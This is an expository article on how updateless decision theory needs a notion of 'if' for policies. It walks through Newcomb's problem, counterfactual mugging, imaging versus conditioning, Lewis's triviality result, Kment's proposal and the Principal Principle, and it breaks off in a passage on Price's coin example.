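# Conditionals in updateless decision theory

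## The decision rules and what an updateless agent needs from a conditional

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of rules for choosing under uncertainty. On the more familiar theories an agent takes in what it has observed, revises its beliefs, and then picks the act that looks best in the light of the revised beliefs. An updateless agent leaves out the revision. It goes back to the beliefs it held before it observed anything, asks how things go if it acts a certain way upon a certain observation, and picks the answer it likes best from there. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, worked out the theory in 2009. Academic writers study much the same idea under the name "ex ante policy optimisation", the term used by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

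The difficulty is the word "if". "How things go if the agent pays" can mean how likely the various outcomes are given that it pays, or what its paying would bring about, and these can differ. The updateless agent also has to apply its "if" to an act upon an observation, rather than to an act alone, and it may never make that observation. The updateless rule modifies the ordinary rules of choice, so those come first.

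### Credence, updating and expected utility

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1, and its credences together obey the axioms of probability. Its prior consists of its credences before any observation. The conditional probability of B given A, P(B|A), is the ratio P(A and B)/P(A), the share of the agent's credence in A that goes to cases where B also holds. When P(A) is zero, the ratio is 0/0 and the conditional probability is undefined. An agent updates by replacing its credences with its credences conditional on what it has learned. For example, an agent that learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises its credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

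Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and in the main cases below it is measured in dollars. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The weights have to vary with the act. For example, a student might decide not to study because studying is a waste of effort if the exam will go well anyway, and also if it will go badly anyway. This reasoning mistakenly treats the chance of passing as fixed. Schwarz assigns utilities to this case in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter. Passing has a utility of 1 with study and 5 without it, and failing has a utility of −8 with study and −2 without it. If the student is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without it, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1,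 and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* writes the weight on a state S for an act A as "P(S if A)". Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the conditional probability P(S|A) for this weight. Causal decision theory (CDT) does not, because one thing can be evidence for another without influencing it. CDT instead weighs outcomes by what the act would bring about.

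### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case where the two rules disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor that is right about such choices 99% of the time has already predicted what the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

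An agent that follows EDT conditions on each act in turn:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So it takes one box. An agent that follows CDT reasons that the predictor has already acted, so nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box. If its credence that the box is full is p, it therefore uses the same p to evaluate both options. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

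Both sides also have arguments beyond the arithmetic. Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice is better. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can take both without waiting for the signal. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers usually reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them rich. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject the claim that the problem rewards irrationality. They argue that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it reasons, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

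A smoking problem challenges the evidential rule (EDT), which might look best if Newcomb's problem were the only test. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both the urge to smoke and cancer. In Schwarz's version, the agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it does not. Smoking adds one unit of utility whether or not the agent gets cancer, and cancer subtracts ten. EDT assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining, so the agent abstains, although it is certain that smoking would make things better. Many philosophers take this as a reason to distrust conditional probabilities as a guide to action. Philosophers have argued about this for over fifty years, and Schwarz does not expect a consensus.

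Yudkowsky and Soares put the disagreement into a single formula. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ outcome; *x*) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, *x* stands for the agent's observations, and the hooked arrow is a placeholder for "if". EDT puts conditional probability in the arrow's place. CDT puts something causal there, in one of several formal versions. Both work with credences that the agent has already updated on *x*, and in Newcomb's problem this makes no difference, because the agent sees nothing that bears on the prediction before it chooses.

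### Two cases in which updating is expensive

Choosing a policy differs from choosing an act once the agent observes something before acting. A policy is a function that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies, and we can evaluate each under the agent's prior, before it observes anything.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. In this example, the small box holds $100, the large box holds $1,000 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing both boxes full. The four policies have the following outcomes.

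| On seeing both full | On seeing the large box empty | What the agent finds | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the large box | takes both | both full | $1,000 |
| takes the large box | takes the large box | both full | $1,000 |
| takes both | takes both | large box empty | $100 |
| takes both | takes the large box | large box empty | $0 |

On the prior, then, one-boxing on seeing two full boxes is worth $1,000, and two-boxing is worth at most $100. An agent that updates on seeing two full boxes is certain that the $1,000 is there. Taking the large box gets it $1,000 and taking both gets it $1,100, so it takes both. EDT and CDT agree here, because once the agent has conditioned on the full box, its act gives it no further evidence about the contents. The predictor can foresee this, so such agents hardly ever see the large box full.

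(There is a wrinkle. With a perfect predictor, "sees both full and takes both" has a prior probability of zero, so the conditional probability that EDT requires does not exist. Allowing the predictor a 1% rate of error repairs this and changes little: the best one-boxing policy is then worth $991 and the best two-boxing policy $110.)

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the common view among philosophers is that taking both boxes is rational here. They challenge this view with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if the driver predicts that they will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver is very good at predicting this. Many people think the passenger should pay, but the two cases have the same structure. In both, a predictor gives a large benefit only to those it expects to give up a small one later, when they can no longer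 lose the large one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent following EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the large box is full, which is odd for a rational agent because the blindfold only deprives it of information.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which Omega, the forum's stock name for an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay. If it pays, it gets nothing in return, whereas an agent that one-boxes in transparent Newcomb at least gets the larger prize.

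Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. After the toss, an agent that updates gives tails a credence of 1, so it refuses, because paying would cost $100 and gain nothing. Nesov stipulates that the deal will never recur and that the agent can't justify paying by appealing to a parallel world where the coin fell the other way. An agent that had known of the offer in advance could have bound itself to pay, say by a contract with a third party that fined it for refusing, but Omega brings up the game only after the toss.

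LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* classes this as dynamic inconsistency because the agent would strictly prefer to commit in advance to a choice that it will not make when the time comes. An agent following EDT agrees to pay if asked at any point before it learns how the coin fell, as long as it takes its decision to be correlated with Omega's prediction. An agent following CDT agrees if asked before Omega examines it, because its agreement can then affect the prediction, but refuses after the examination, even if it has not yet learned how the coin fell.

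The same structure appears in cases without a strange benefactor. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a game in which Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If Alice draws a low card, showing it brings *p* down to zero, so she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses the full dollar when she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore loses her 50 cents on average, while always hiding loses her 25 cents whichever card she draws. To minimize her average loss, Alice has to hide a low card even after she has drawn it, when showing it would reduce her loss to zero.

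Whether an updateless agent should pay depends on its prior as well as on the story. One commenter under Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives No-mega a probability of *q* and Omega the rest, paying is worth (1 − *q*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *q* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only while *q* is below about 33%. The $4,950 figure assumes a prior on which Omega's offer is the only one of its kind. This doesn't refute the updateless rule, which was always relative to a prior. An updating agent may also end up paying. If Omega predicts by running a simulation, the agent being asked for $100 may suspect that it is the simulation, and then its answer could cause Omega to pay the $10,000. Cooper and colleagues study this reasoning in general, starting from Newcomb's problem, where the same suspicion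 can lead a causal decision theorist to take one box. The figures above assume that the agent has no such suspicion.

### The proposal of 2009

Nesov ended his March 2009 post by asking whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been talking for some time about an unpublished "timeless decision theory". In August Wei Dai, tired of waiting for it, put together a theory from ideas circulating on the forum and some new ones. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) has the reader imagine being a decision algorithm, a program S that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and returns an output. S has to consider what follows if it returns Y rather than Z on input X. If it returns Y, any other program that calls S with that input will receive Y, and any program that computes the same thing by a different route will also get Y. If the physical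 world is a program that contains S, then choosing an output amounts to choosing how that program runs.

S never updates. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program (with heads and tails swapped) in which the agent starts with $100. If S outputs "give $100" when asked, the agent ends with $0 if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with $100 either way. S therefore pays, provided it expects Omega's prediction to match its output, and averages $4,950 more than by refusing, the same figure as Nesov's.

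Dai's next example is meant to show that an updateless agent does as well as an updating one in everyday cases. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one by one without replacement. Before each draw, S states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored for accuracy. The best answer after any sequence of draws is the fraction of red balls among those remaining, which is also what an updating agent would say. S's answer after one sequence has no effect on its score after any other, so the other sequences don't affect which answer is best. Updating and updateless agents choose differently only when what the agent does upon one observation affects what happens when it observes something else.

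The current LessWrong entry defines the theory by policies, so that the best agent is the one with the best mapping from observations to acts, as estimated by its prior. In Dai's first version, the agent chose an output for one input at a time, and this difference matters for coordination between an agent's own choices. Neither version includes an account of what follows from an output. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which somehow supplies the agent's beliefs about the consequences of each output, and describes how to handle such uncertainty as an open problem.

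### An "if" with no event behind it

*Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant 2017) showed that this gap also exists in the plain probabilistic case, though for a while it had seemed confined to the theory's treatment of mathematics. Suppose the agent has a prior over triples of an observation *o*, an act *a*, and a utility U. An agent following EDT, on seeing *o*, computes P(U | *o* and *a*) for each act and chooses the best. An updateless agent wants to suppose that it does *a* given *o* without conditioning on *o* itself. It needs something like P(U | (*a* given *o*)), but "*a* given *o*" is not an event.

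In probability theory, an event is a set of possible cases. With two observations and two acts, and leaving utilities aside, the prior assigns credence to four cases, so there are sixteen events. "The agent observes *o*₁ and does *a*₁" is an event with one member, and "the agent does *a*₁" is an event with two. To treat "*a*₁ given *o*₁" as an event, one would have to decide whether it holds in the case where the agent observes *o*₂ and does *a*₂. The description of that case doesn't settle this, because it includes what the agent did upon observing *o*₂ but not what the agent would have done upon observing *o*₁.

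The obvious repairs fail. In counterfactual mugging, conditioning on "tails, and the agent pays" is updating. It excludes every case in which the coin fell heads, including those in which the agent receives $10,000, and so gives −$100. Dropping the observation and conditioning only on "the agent pays" gives the same answer, because the agent pays only on tails. One could instead add a variable for the agent's policy to the prior and specify the probability of everything else given each policy. Demski (2017), in *The Happy Dance Problem*, calls this "just cheating", since one must already know how to condition on a policy to fill in those probabilities, and suspects that this trick is what hid the difficulty for so long. In the summary by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, for example, the expected utility of an input-output mapping *f* is the sum of M(*f*, E) ×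 U(E) over the ways E that things might go. This formula is definite once M is given, which makes it easy to overlook that M is itself the conditional.

A satisfactory reading would have to get M from something the agent can be expected to have, and it would have to treat different cases differently. In counterfactual mugging the policy must leave the coin at one half and change what the agent receives on heads. In transparent Newcomb it must change the probability of the observation itself, since whether the agent ever sees two full boxes depends on what it would do if it saw them. In an ordinary case, where the observation is only the weather, the policy should do neither. The literature supplies these candidates:

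- It could be a matter of conditional probability, so that the agent raises P(*a* | *o*) to one, leaves the probability of *o* as it was, and recomputes its expected utility.
- It could be the material conditional "not *o*, or *a*", which is an ordinary event and is false only where the agent observes *o* and does something other than *a*.
- It could be a counterfactual conditional, a statement of what would be the case if the agent acted in that way, which requires a method of supposing such as the "imaging" that Fusco contrasts with conditioning.
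- It could be about chance, so that the agent weighs outcomes by the objective probability they would have, whatever anyone believes about them.
- It could be an observation counterfactual, a fact about what the agent's program does on the input *o*, true or false even in cases where that input never comes.
- It could be a logical counterfactual, the supposition that a fixed computation gives an output which, as a matter of mathematics, it may not give.

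## Supposing an act: conditional probability and counterfactual conditionals

Decision theorists have mostly studied "if" for single acts, without an observation that the act responds to. Two of the candidates listed above, conditional probability and the counterfactual conditional, come from this work. Ordinary English distinguishes them, as in a pair of sentences that the philosopher Ernest Adams published in 1970. Nearly everyone accepts "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because we know somebody shot him. Far fewer people accept "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have", because it requires a second assassin who would have shot him.

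### Two ways of supposing

In both sentences, the listener supposes the same thing, that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy. *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* (Elstein and Williams, 2014) argues that the difference must therefore lie in how the listener supposes it. To suppose something as actual is to treat it like new evidence and add it to everything else one knows. We have plenty of evidence that somebody shot Kennedy, and it doesn't depend on Oswald being the killer, so we keep it and conclude that someone else shot him. The same inference can fail in other cases. Someone who believes the Romanovs were shot only because of evidence against the Bolsheviks might conclude, on learning that the Bolsheviks were innocent, that the Romanovs were not shot.

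Supposing something as counterfactual means setting aside some of what one knows. To suppose that Oswald hadn't shot, one starts from the world as it was before the shot, leaves the shot out, and works out what would have happened next. Elstein and Williams point out that people need this kind of supposition to test hypotheses as well as to make decisions. An investigator who has just seen an explosion can't test whether a certain chemical was present by supposing as actual that it was, because the explosion is already part of the evidence and so happens under almost any such supposition. The investigator has to ask whether the explosion would have happened if the chemical had been there.

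With this distinction, EDT and CDT become a single formula. Let the states S be the possibilities that, together with an act A, settle the outcome. The value of A is then

Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S),

where the sum runs over the states. EDT supposes the act as actual, and CDT supposes it as counterfactual. Elstein and Williams identify the probability of S, with A supposed as actual, with the conditional probability P(S|A), because supposing of this kind is simulated updating. (The match isn't perfect. Someone can suppose that it is raining and that they don't believe it, but they can't learn that it is raining without coming to believe it.)

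There is no similarly uncontroversial formula for the probability of S when A is supposed counterfactually. Elstein and Williams treat the competing versions of CDT as competing accounts of this probability. They favour an account based on objective chance, while the older accounts rely on counterfactual conditionals.

### What the causal formulas assume

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) say that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. Their formula, which Robert Stalnaker had also proposed, weights each outcome O by P(A □→ O), the agent's credence in the counterfactual "if I were to do A, O would happen". In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence in "if I took one box, I would get the million" is its credence that the box is full, so the formula gives CDT's usual answer.

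This formula works only if a definite outcome would follow from each act, including acts the agent doesn't perform. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows how it fails otherwise. Someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100, so you should refuse. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Both have a credence of zero, so the weighted sum is zero, and the formula rates the bet as highly as keeping your money.

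David Lewis's 1981 formula assumes less. It uses dependency hypotheses, Lewis's term for full accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The value of A is the sum of P(K) × V(A and K) over the dependency hypotheses K, where V(A and K) is the value the agent expects if it does A and K is true. Lewis takes each K to specify what the objective chances would be under each act. The coin needs only one such hypothesis, which is that heads would have a chance of one half if you took the bet. The bet is then worth −$99.50, as it should be.

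Lewis's formula weights each K by P(K), the agent's unconditional credence in K, whereas EDT uses P(K|A). An agent that is about to take one box has evidence that the opaque box is full, but Lewis's formula does not use that evidence to compare the acts.

Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce allow that even the chances under an act may be indefinite. They use a function that takes a world and an act and returns a probability distribution over worlds where the agent performs that act. CDT then uses the average of these distributions, weighted by the agent's credence in each starting world. Gallow proves that the formulas agree when the stronger assumptions hold, so each generalises the one before.

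Despite the name, none of these rules requires the agent to do whatever is most likely to cause a good outcome. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* shows the difference with an example about two buttons. If anyone presses either button today, the world will improve tomorrow, and later presses do nothing. You know that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but you have no reason to do so, because the improvement will come anyway and you don't care who causes it. Under a rule that counts causes, you should press, while P(A □→ O) is the same for pressing and not pressing. Gallow likewise argues that causal decision theorists have relied on counterfactuals from the start and have differed mainly over how much is counterfactually definite.

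### Conditioning and imaging on four worlds

Joyce's general form uses an operation called imaging, which is easiest to understand when each world has a single nearest world where the agent does A. To image on A, the agent moves all its credence in each world to the nearest world where it does A. A world where the agent already does A is its own nearest world, so its credence stays there. Conditioning instead removes the worlds where the agent doesn't do A and scales up the credences of the rest in proportion.

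Four worlds are enough to model Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent considers itself equally likely to take one box or two. On the usual causal view, the nearest worlds where the agent chooses differently are those where the opaque box has the same contents.

| World | What the agent gets | Prior | Conditioned on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing | Conditioned on two-boxing | Imaged on two-boxing |
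|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box, full | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| one box, empty | $0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| two boxes, full | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| two boxes, empty | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Expected value | | | $990,000 | $500,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Most of the difference comes from the last world, where the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Conditioning on one-boxing discards this world's probability of 0.495. Imaging moves it to the world where the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, because the agent can no longer change the box's contents.

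The imaged values also depend on what the agent expects to do. If it is 80% confident that it will take one box, its credence that the opaque box is full rises to 0.794, and the imaged values rise to $794,000 and $795,000. The conditional values don't change. Two-boxing still has the higher imaged value by $1,000, which is the dominance argument in a different form.

In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, Pearl (1993) equates the change in probability after an observation with conditioning, and the change after an action with imaging. In a drought, for example, finding the ground wet is evidence about the weather, but watering the ground is not. Pearl considers philosophers' accounts of nearest worlds too general, because they don't require nearness to respect the direction of causes. On his account, this constraint can come from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow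 from each variable to whatever it directly influences.

Imaging needs something of this kind, because with another measure of nearness it gives the evidential answer. Suppose the nearest world is the one where the predictor is still right if it was right before, and still wrong if it was wrong before. The 0.495 from "two boxes, empty" then moves to "one box, full", and the 0.005 from "two boxes, full" moves to "one box, empty". This gives a probability of 0.99 that the box is full and 0.01 that it is empty, the same as conditioning on taking one box. This reading of the counterfactual is called backtracking, because it involves reasoning from the act back to its causes. People sometimes talk this way ("if I took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it"), so causal decision theorists have to explain why deliberation should use the other reading.

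### What the triviality result rules out

Lewis proved in 1976 that, outside trivial cases, no conditional proposition has a probability that always equals the conditional probability. *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis 1986) restates and extends the result. If there were such a proposition, EDT could use the same formula as Gibbard and Harper, with a different "if". An updateless agent would also have an event to condition on, which Garrabrant's "*a* given *o*" is not.

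Let A → C be the supposed proposition. Suppose that P(A → C) = P(C|A) for every rational credence function P with P(A) > 0, and that rational credences remain rational after updating. Now take any credence function that gives positive probability both to A with C and to A without C.

1. By the ordinary laws of probability, P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not C) × P(not C).
2. An agent that has updated on C gives A → C the credence P(A → C | C). By assumption, this must equal its new conditional probability of C given A. The agent is certain of C, so the value is 1.
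3. An agent that has updated on "not C" is certain that C is false, so by the same reasoning P(A → C | not C) is 0.
4. Therefore P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C). But P(A → C) was supposed to equal P(C|A), so P(C|A) = P(C).

A would then never be evidence for or against C, which is absurd. For a fair die, the proposition "if even, then six" would have to have probability both 1/3 and 1/6.

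Lewis's 1986 paper closes some gaps in this argument. The proof still works if agents update only on the members of some finite set of mutually exclusive possibilities, so it doesn't require that every proposition could be someone's total evidence. A version of the result also holds for agents that only shift their credences towards their evidence without becoming completely certain of it, which may be all that sensible people ever do.

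Lewis acknowledges one remaining way out, which is that the arrow might stand for a different proposition for each credence function, so that its meaning changes when the agent updates. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that results like Lewis's don't justify rejecting the equation, because they rely on too demanding a view of what makes a constraint on credences a rational requirement.

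The result doesn't affect EDT, because EDT uses the ratio P(A and C)/P(A), which exists whether or not any single proposition has it as its probability. It doesn't affect imaging either, because imaging isn't meant to match the conditional probability. The probability of A □→ C equals the probability of C after imaging on A, provided each world has a single nearest world where A holds.

The four worlds show where Lewis's proof breaks down for this conditional. Let C be "the agent leaves with some money", which is false only in the world where it takes one box and finds nothing. An agent that learns C and then conditions on one-boxing remains certain of C. If it instead images on one-boxing, its credence in "two boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty", where C is false. The probability of C then falls to about one half, so the second step of the proof fails.

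An updateless agent gains little by setting aside a proof that depends on updating, because the difficulty arises even for a single credence function. When a fair die is thrown once, the probability of every event is a multiple of 1/6, but the probability of a one given that the die doesn't land on six is 1/5. So no event in that set has the probability that the conditional would need. One can add further cases to create such an event, but then one has to say what the new cases represent and how likely they are.

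### Letting preference choose the conditional

Brian Skyrms, another founder of CDT, preferred to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals because counterfactuals in English are ambiguous. Gallow explains that Skyrms's own counterfactuals hold fixed, by stipulation, everything outside the agent's influence. A two-boxer will find that stipulation natural, but a one-boxer may ask why it is the right one.

One could instead use rational preference to determine which conditional belongs in deliberation. If it is rational to prefer one act to another, then deliberation should use an "if" on which the preferred act has higher expected utility. Combined with Gibbard and Harper's formula, this approach also requires every act to have a definite result, even acts the agent doesn't perform. Conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and B, either "if A, then B" or "if A, then not B" is true,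 might seem to guarantee this.

One can accept conditional excluded middle and still deny that either disjunct is definitely true. In Gallow's coin bet, for example, it may be true that the coin would have landed heads or would have landed tails, while nothing settles which. Conditional excluded middle alone then doesn't give Gibbard and Harper's formula the definite outcomes it needs.

The approach also risks circularity. Decision theory is supposed to explain which preferences are rational, and a conditional chosen to fit those preferences can't then justify them. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer would arrive at the backtracking conditional and a two-boxer at the non-backtracking one, and neither would have learned who is right. The approach does test whether someone's preferences are consistent with each other, since a conditional that fits their preferences about simple bets may not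 fit their preferences in complicated cases, but that is all it tests.

A strong enough consistency argument might still settle which conditional to use without first assuming that one-boxing is rational. For example, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski claims that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, and concludes that EDT has the right counterfactuals.

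### Kment's combination of the two rules

Kment's argument starts from a bet that embarrasses CDT. Arif Ahmed invented the bet, and *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents a version in which Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition written on a slip of paper in his pocket. In Kment's version the agent bets by raising its arm or keeping it down. The proposition P is that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, makes it inevitable that the agent keeps its arm down. The agent is certain that the past and the laws determine everything. The payoffs are:

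| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keeps its arm down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is about the past and the laws, which the agent can't influence, so CDT uses the same credence *p* for both acts. Raising the arm is worth 11*p* − 1 dollars and keeping it down is worth 11*p* − 10, so CDT recommends raising it, whatever *p* is. But P is false if the agent raises its arm, so the act CDT recommends is certain to lose $1. The agent is certain to win $1 if it keeps its arm down, because P is then true.

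The problem comes from which worlds count as nearest. On the standard view, the nearest world where the agent raises its arm shares our past until just before the act, when a small violation of our laws occurs. P is about our own past and laws, so it can be true there even though the agent raises its arm. The agent is certain that it doesn't live in such a world, but imaging still moves credence there. Keeping the laws and letting the past differ slightly gives the right answer to Ahmed's bet, but the same problem returns when Kment changes the proposition to concern the actual state of the universe yesterday and whatever the laws may be.

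Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) describe growing pressure to give up either CDT or the idea that agents have real choices even if determinism may be true. Fusco defends CDT against a related challenge from Adam Elga.

Kment explains the problem with a principle called Fixity. If an agent is certain of some fact and certain that its decision doesn't affect that fact, it should remain certain of the fact whatever act it supposes. If there is no backwards causation, the past and the laws are such facts, and so is the connection between raising the arm and P's being false. CDT violates Fixity when it gives credence to worlds where the arm goes up and P is true.

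The resulting procedure has three steps. The agent groups the worlds it thinks possible, so that all the worlds in a group share the same unaffected facts. To assess an act, it discards every group that contains no world where it performs the act. It then averages the results of the act over the remaining groups, in proportion to its credence in each. (Kment assumes that the act and the unaffected facts together always settle the outcome.)

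This procedure agrees with EDT if the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine what it does, and with CDT if it is certain that they leave its act open. Otherwise the value of the act is a weighted average of its evidential value, assuming those facts determine what the agent does, and its causal value, assuming they don't. The weights are the agent's credences in these two assumptions after it discards the groups that rule the act out.

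For example, suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has a credence of one half that its act is predetermined. It thinks one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely in either case, and that predetermination doesn't affect the predictor's reliability. To assess one-boxing, the agent discards the quarter of its credence on which the facts force it to take both boxes. A third of the remaining credence is that it is predetermined to one-box, and two thirds is that its act is not predetermined. One-boxing is therefore worth 1/3 × $990,000 + 2/3 × $500,000, or about $663,000. The same calculation for two-boxing gives about $338,000.

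The evidential part favours one-boxing by $979,000, while the causal part favours two-boxing by only $1,000. With these numbers, the agent should take one box if its credence in predetermination exceeds about 0.2%. Kment describes the theory as agreeing with CDT in some Newcomb problems and with EDT in others, but with the usual prizes, an agent should take both boxes only if it is very sure that its choice is open. Kment accepts that the general principle behind the dominance argument must be given up and proposes a restricted version.

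Another of Kment's cases shows a stranger consequence. An agent must assert that a certain principle L is true or assert that it is false, and it cares only about asserting a truth. It has three hypotheses:

- With credence 0.6, L is true and the facts force the agent to deny it.
- With credence 0.1, L is true and the facts force the agent to assert it.
- With credence 0.3, L is false and the facts leave the agent's act open.

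The agent is 70% confident of L, and in this case what it asserts is no evidence about L, so EDT tells it to assert L. On Kment's account, the agent assesses the assertion by discarding the hypothesis with probability 0.6, because on that hypothesis it can't make the assertion. That leaves 0.1 for L and 0.3 against it, so the assertion has a 1/4 probability of being true. To assess the denial, the agent instead discards the hypothesis with probability 0.1. That leaves 0.6 for L and 0.3 against it, so the denial has a 1/3 probability of being true. On this account, then, the agent should deny a principle that it thinks is probably true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. Readers who don't will probably object that the agent discards different hypotheses for different acts, so it never compares the two acts against the same set of possibilities.

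### From an act to a rule for acting

All of these methods take an act as their input, but an updateless agent needs to suppose a policy. In counterfactual mugging, the policy to evaluate is paying when Omega asks, and Omega asks only on tails. Conditioning on the act of paying therefore discards the heads worlds, as before. Kment's procedure also discards them, because the act doesn't affect the coin. Imaging moves their credence to worlds where the agent pays, which are all tails worlds. Each method values paying at −$100. Adjusting the nearness relation can't change this, because the agent doesn't pay in any world where it receives $10,000.

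Pearl's theory deals with advice of the form "you ought to do A if C", where C can be an observation. It evaluates such advice by first updating on C and then working out the effects of doing A. In one of Pearl's examples, a robot complains that it is too dark, and another tells it to push the light switch up. On hearing that the switch is already up, the second robot tells it to push the switch down. Updating first is sensible in this case, but in counterfactual mugging C is Omega's request, and updating on it makes the agent certain that the coin landed tails before it has supposed anything about its own behaviour.

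The agent could instead suppose a whole conditional, "if Omega asked, I would pay". This can also be true in heads worlds, so imaging on it doesn't have to change how the coin landed. But the agent then needs a view about which worlds are nearest when its disposition is different. If Omega has already made its prediction and the nearest worlds keep that prediction fixed, a disposition to pay costs $50 on average and brings in nothing. If the prediction changes along with the disposition, the disposition is worth $4,950 on average.

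## Chance or credence: which probabilities should weigh the outcomes

An agent can use chances, instead of ranking worlds by nearness, to decide whether Omega's prediction stays fixed under the supposition that the agent is disposed to pay. Chances change over time. A coin in the air may have a one-half chance of landing heads, but once it is lying on the table that chance is 1 or 0. Similarly, the chance that Omega predicts payment depends on the agent's disposition only until Omega makes the prediction. An agent that weighs outcomes by chances therefore has to choose which time's chances to use. It also has to decide what to do when it knows something that those chances leave out.

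### The Principal Principle and its exception

In 1980 David Lewis proposed a rule connecting the two kinds of probability, the Principal Principle. An agent that knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. More exactly, a reasonable initial credence function P satisfies

P(X | Ch(X) = *x* and E) = *x*,

where Ch(X) is the chance of X at a given time and E is any further evidence that is admissible. Evidence is admissible if it bears on X only by bearing on the chance of X. Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, gives an example about tomorrow's weather. That it has rained for three days is admissible, because it affects how likely rain is. That everyone will be carrying umbrellas tomorrow is not.

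The standard example of inadmissible evidence is a crystal ball that shows how a coin will land. Even if the coin is fair, an agent that trusts the ball shouldn't keep a credence of one half. Lewis called it an "obvious blunder" to have a credence of one half that a fair coin will land heads on a given one of the next 100 tosses, given that it will land heads on 99 of them. The exception matters even if crystal balls don't exist, since an agent only needs good reason to think it has one. But Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, complains that the content of the Principal Principle depends on what counts as admissible, and that philosophers don't agree about this.

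### Price's coin

Lewis therefore lets evidence override chance in setting credences. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that this fits poorly with Lewis's causal decision theory. Price imagines a free bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for correctly betting on heads and $50 for tails. An informant who always tells the truth says that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when the agent bets, and about half the time otherwise. The coin is still fair, because a fair coin can produce any sequence of results, though it is strange that anyone would know the pattern in advance.

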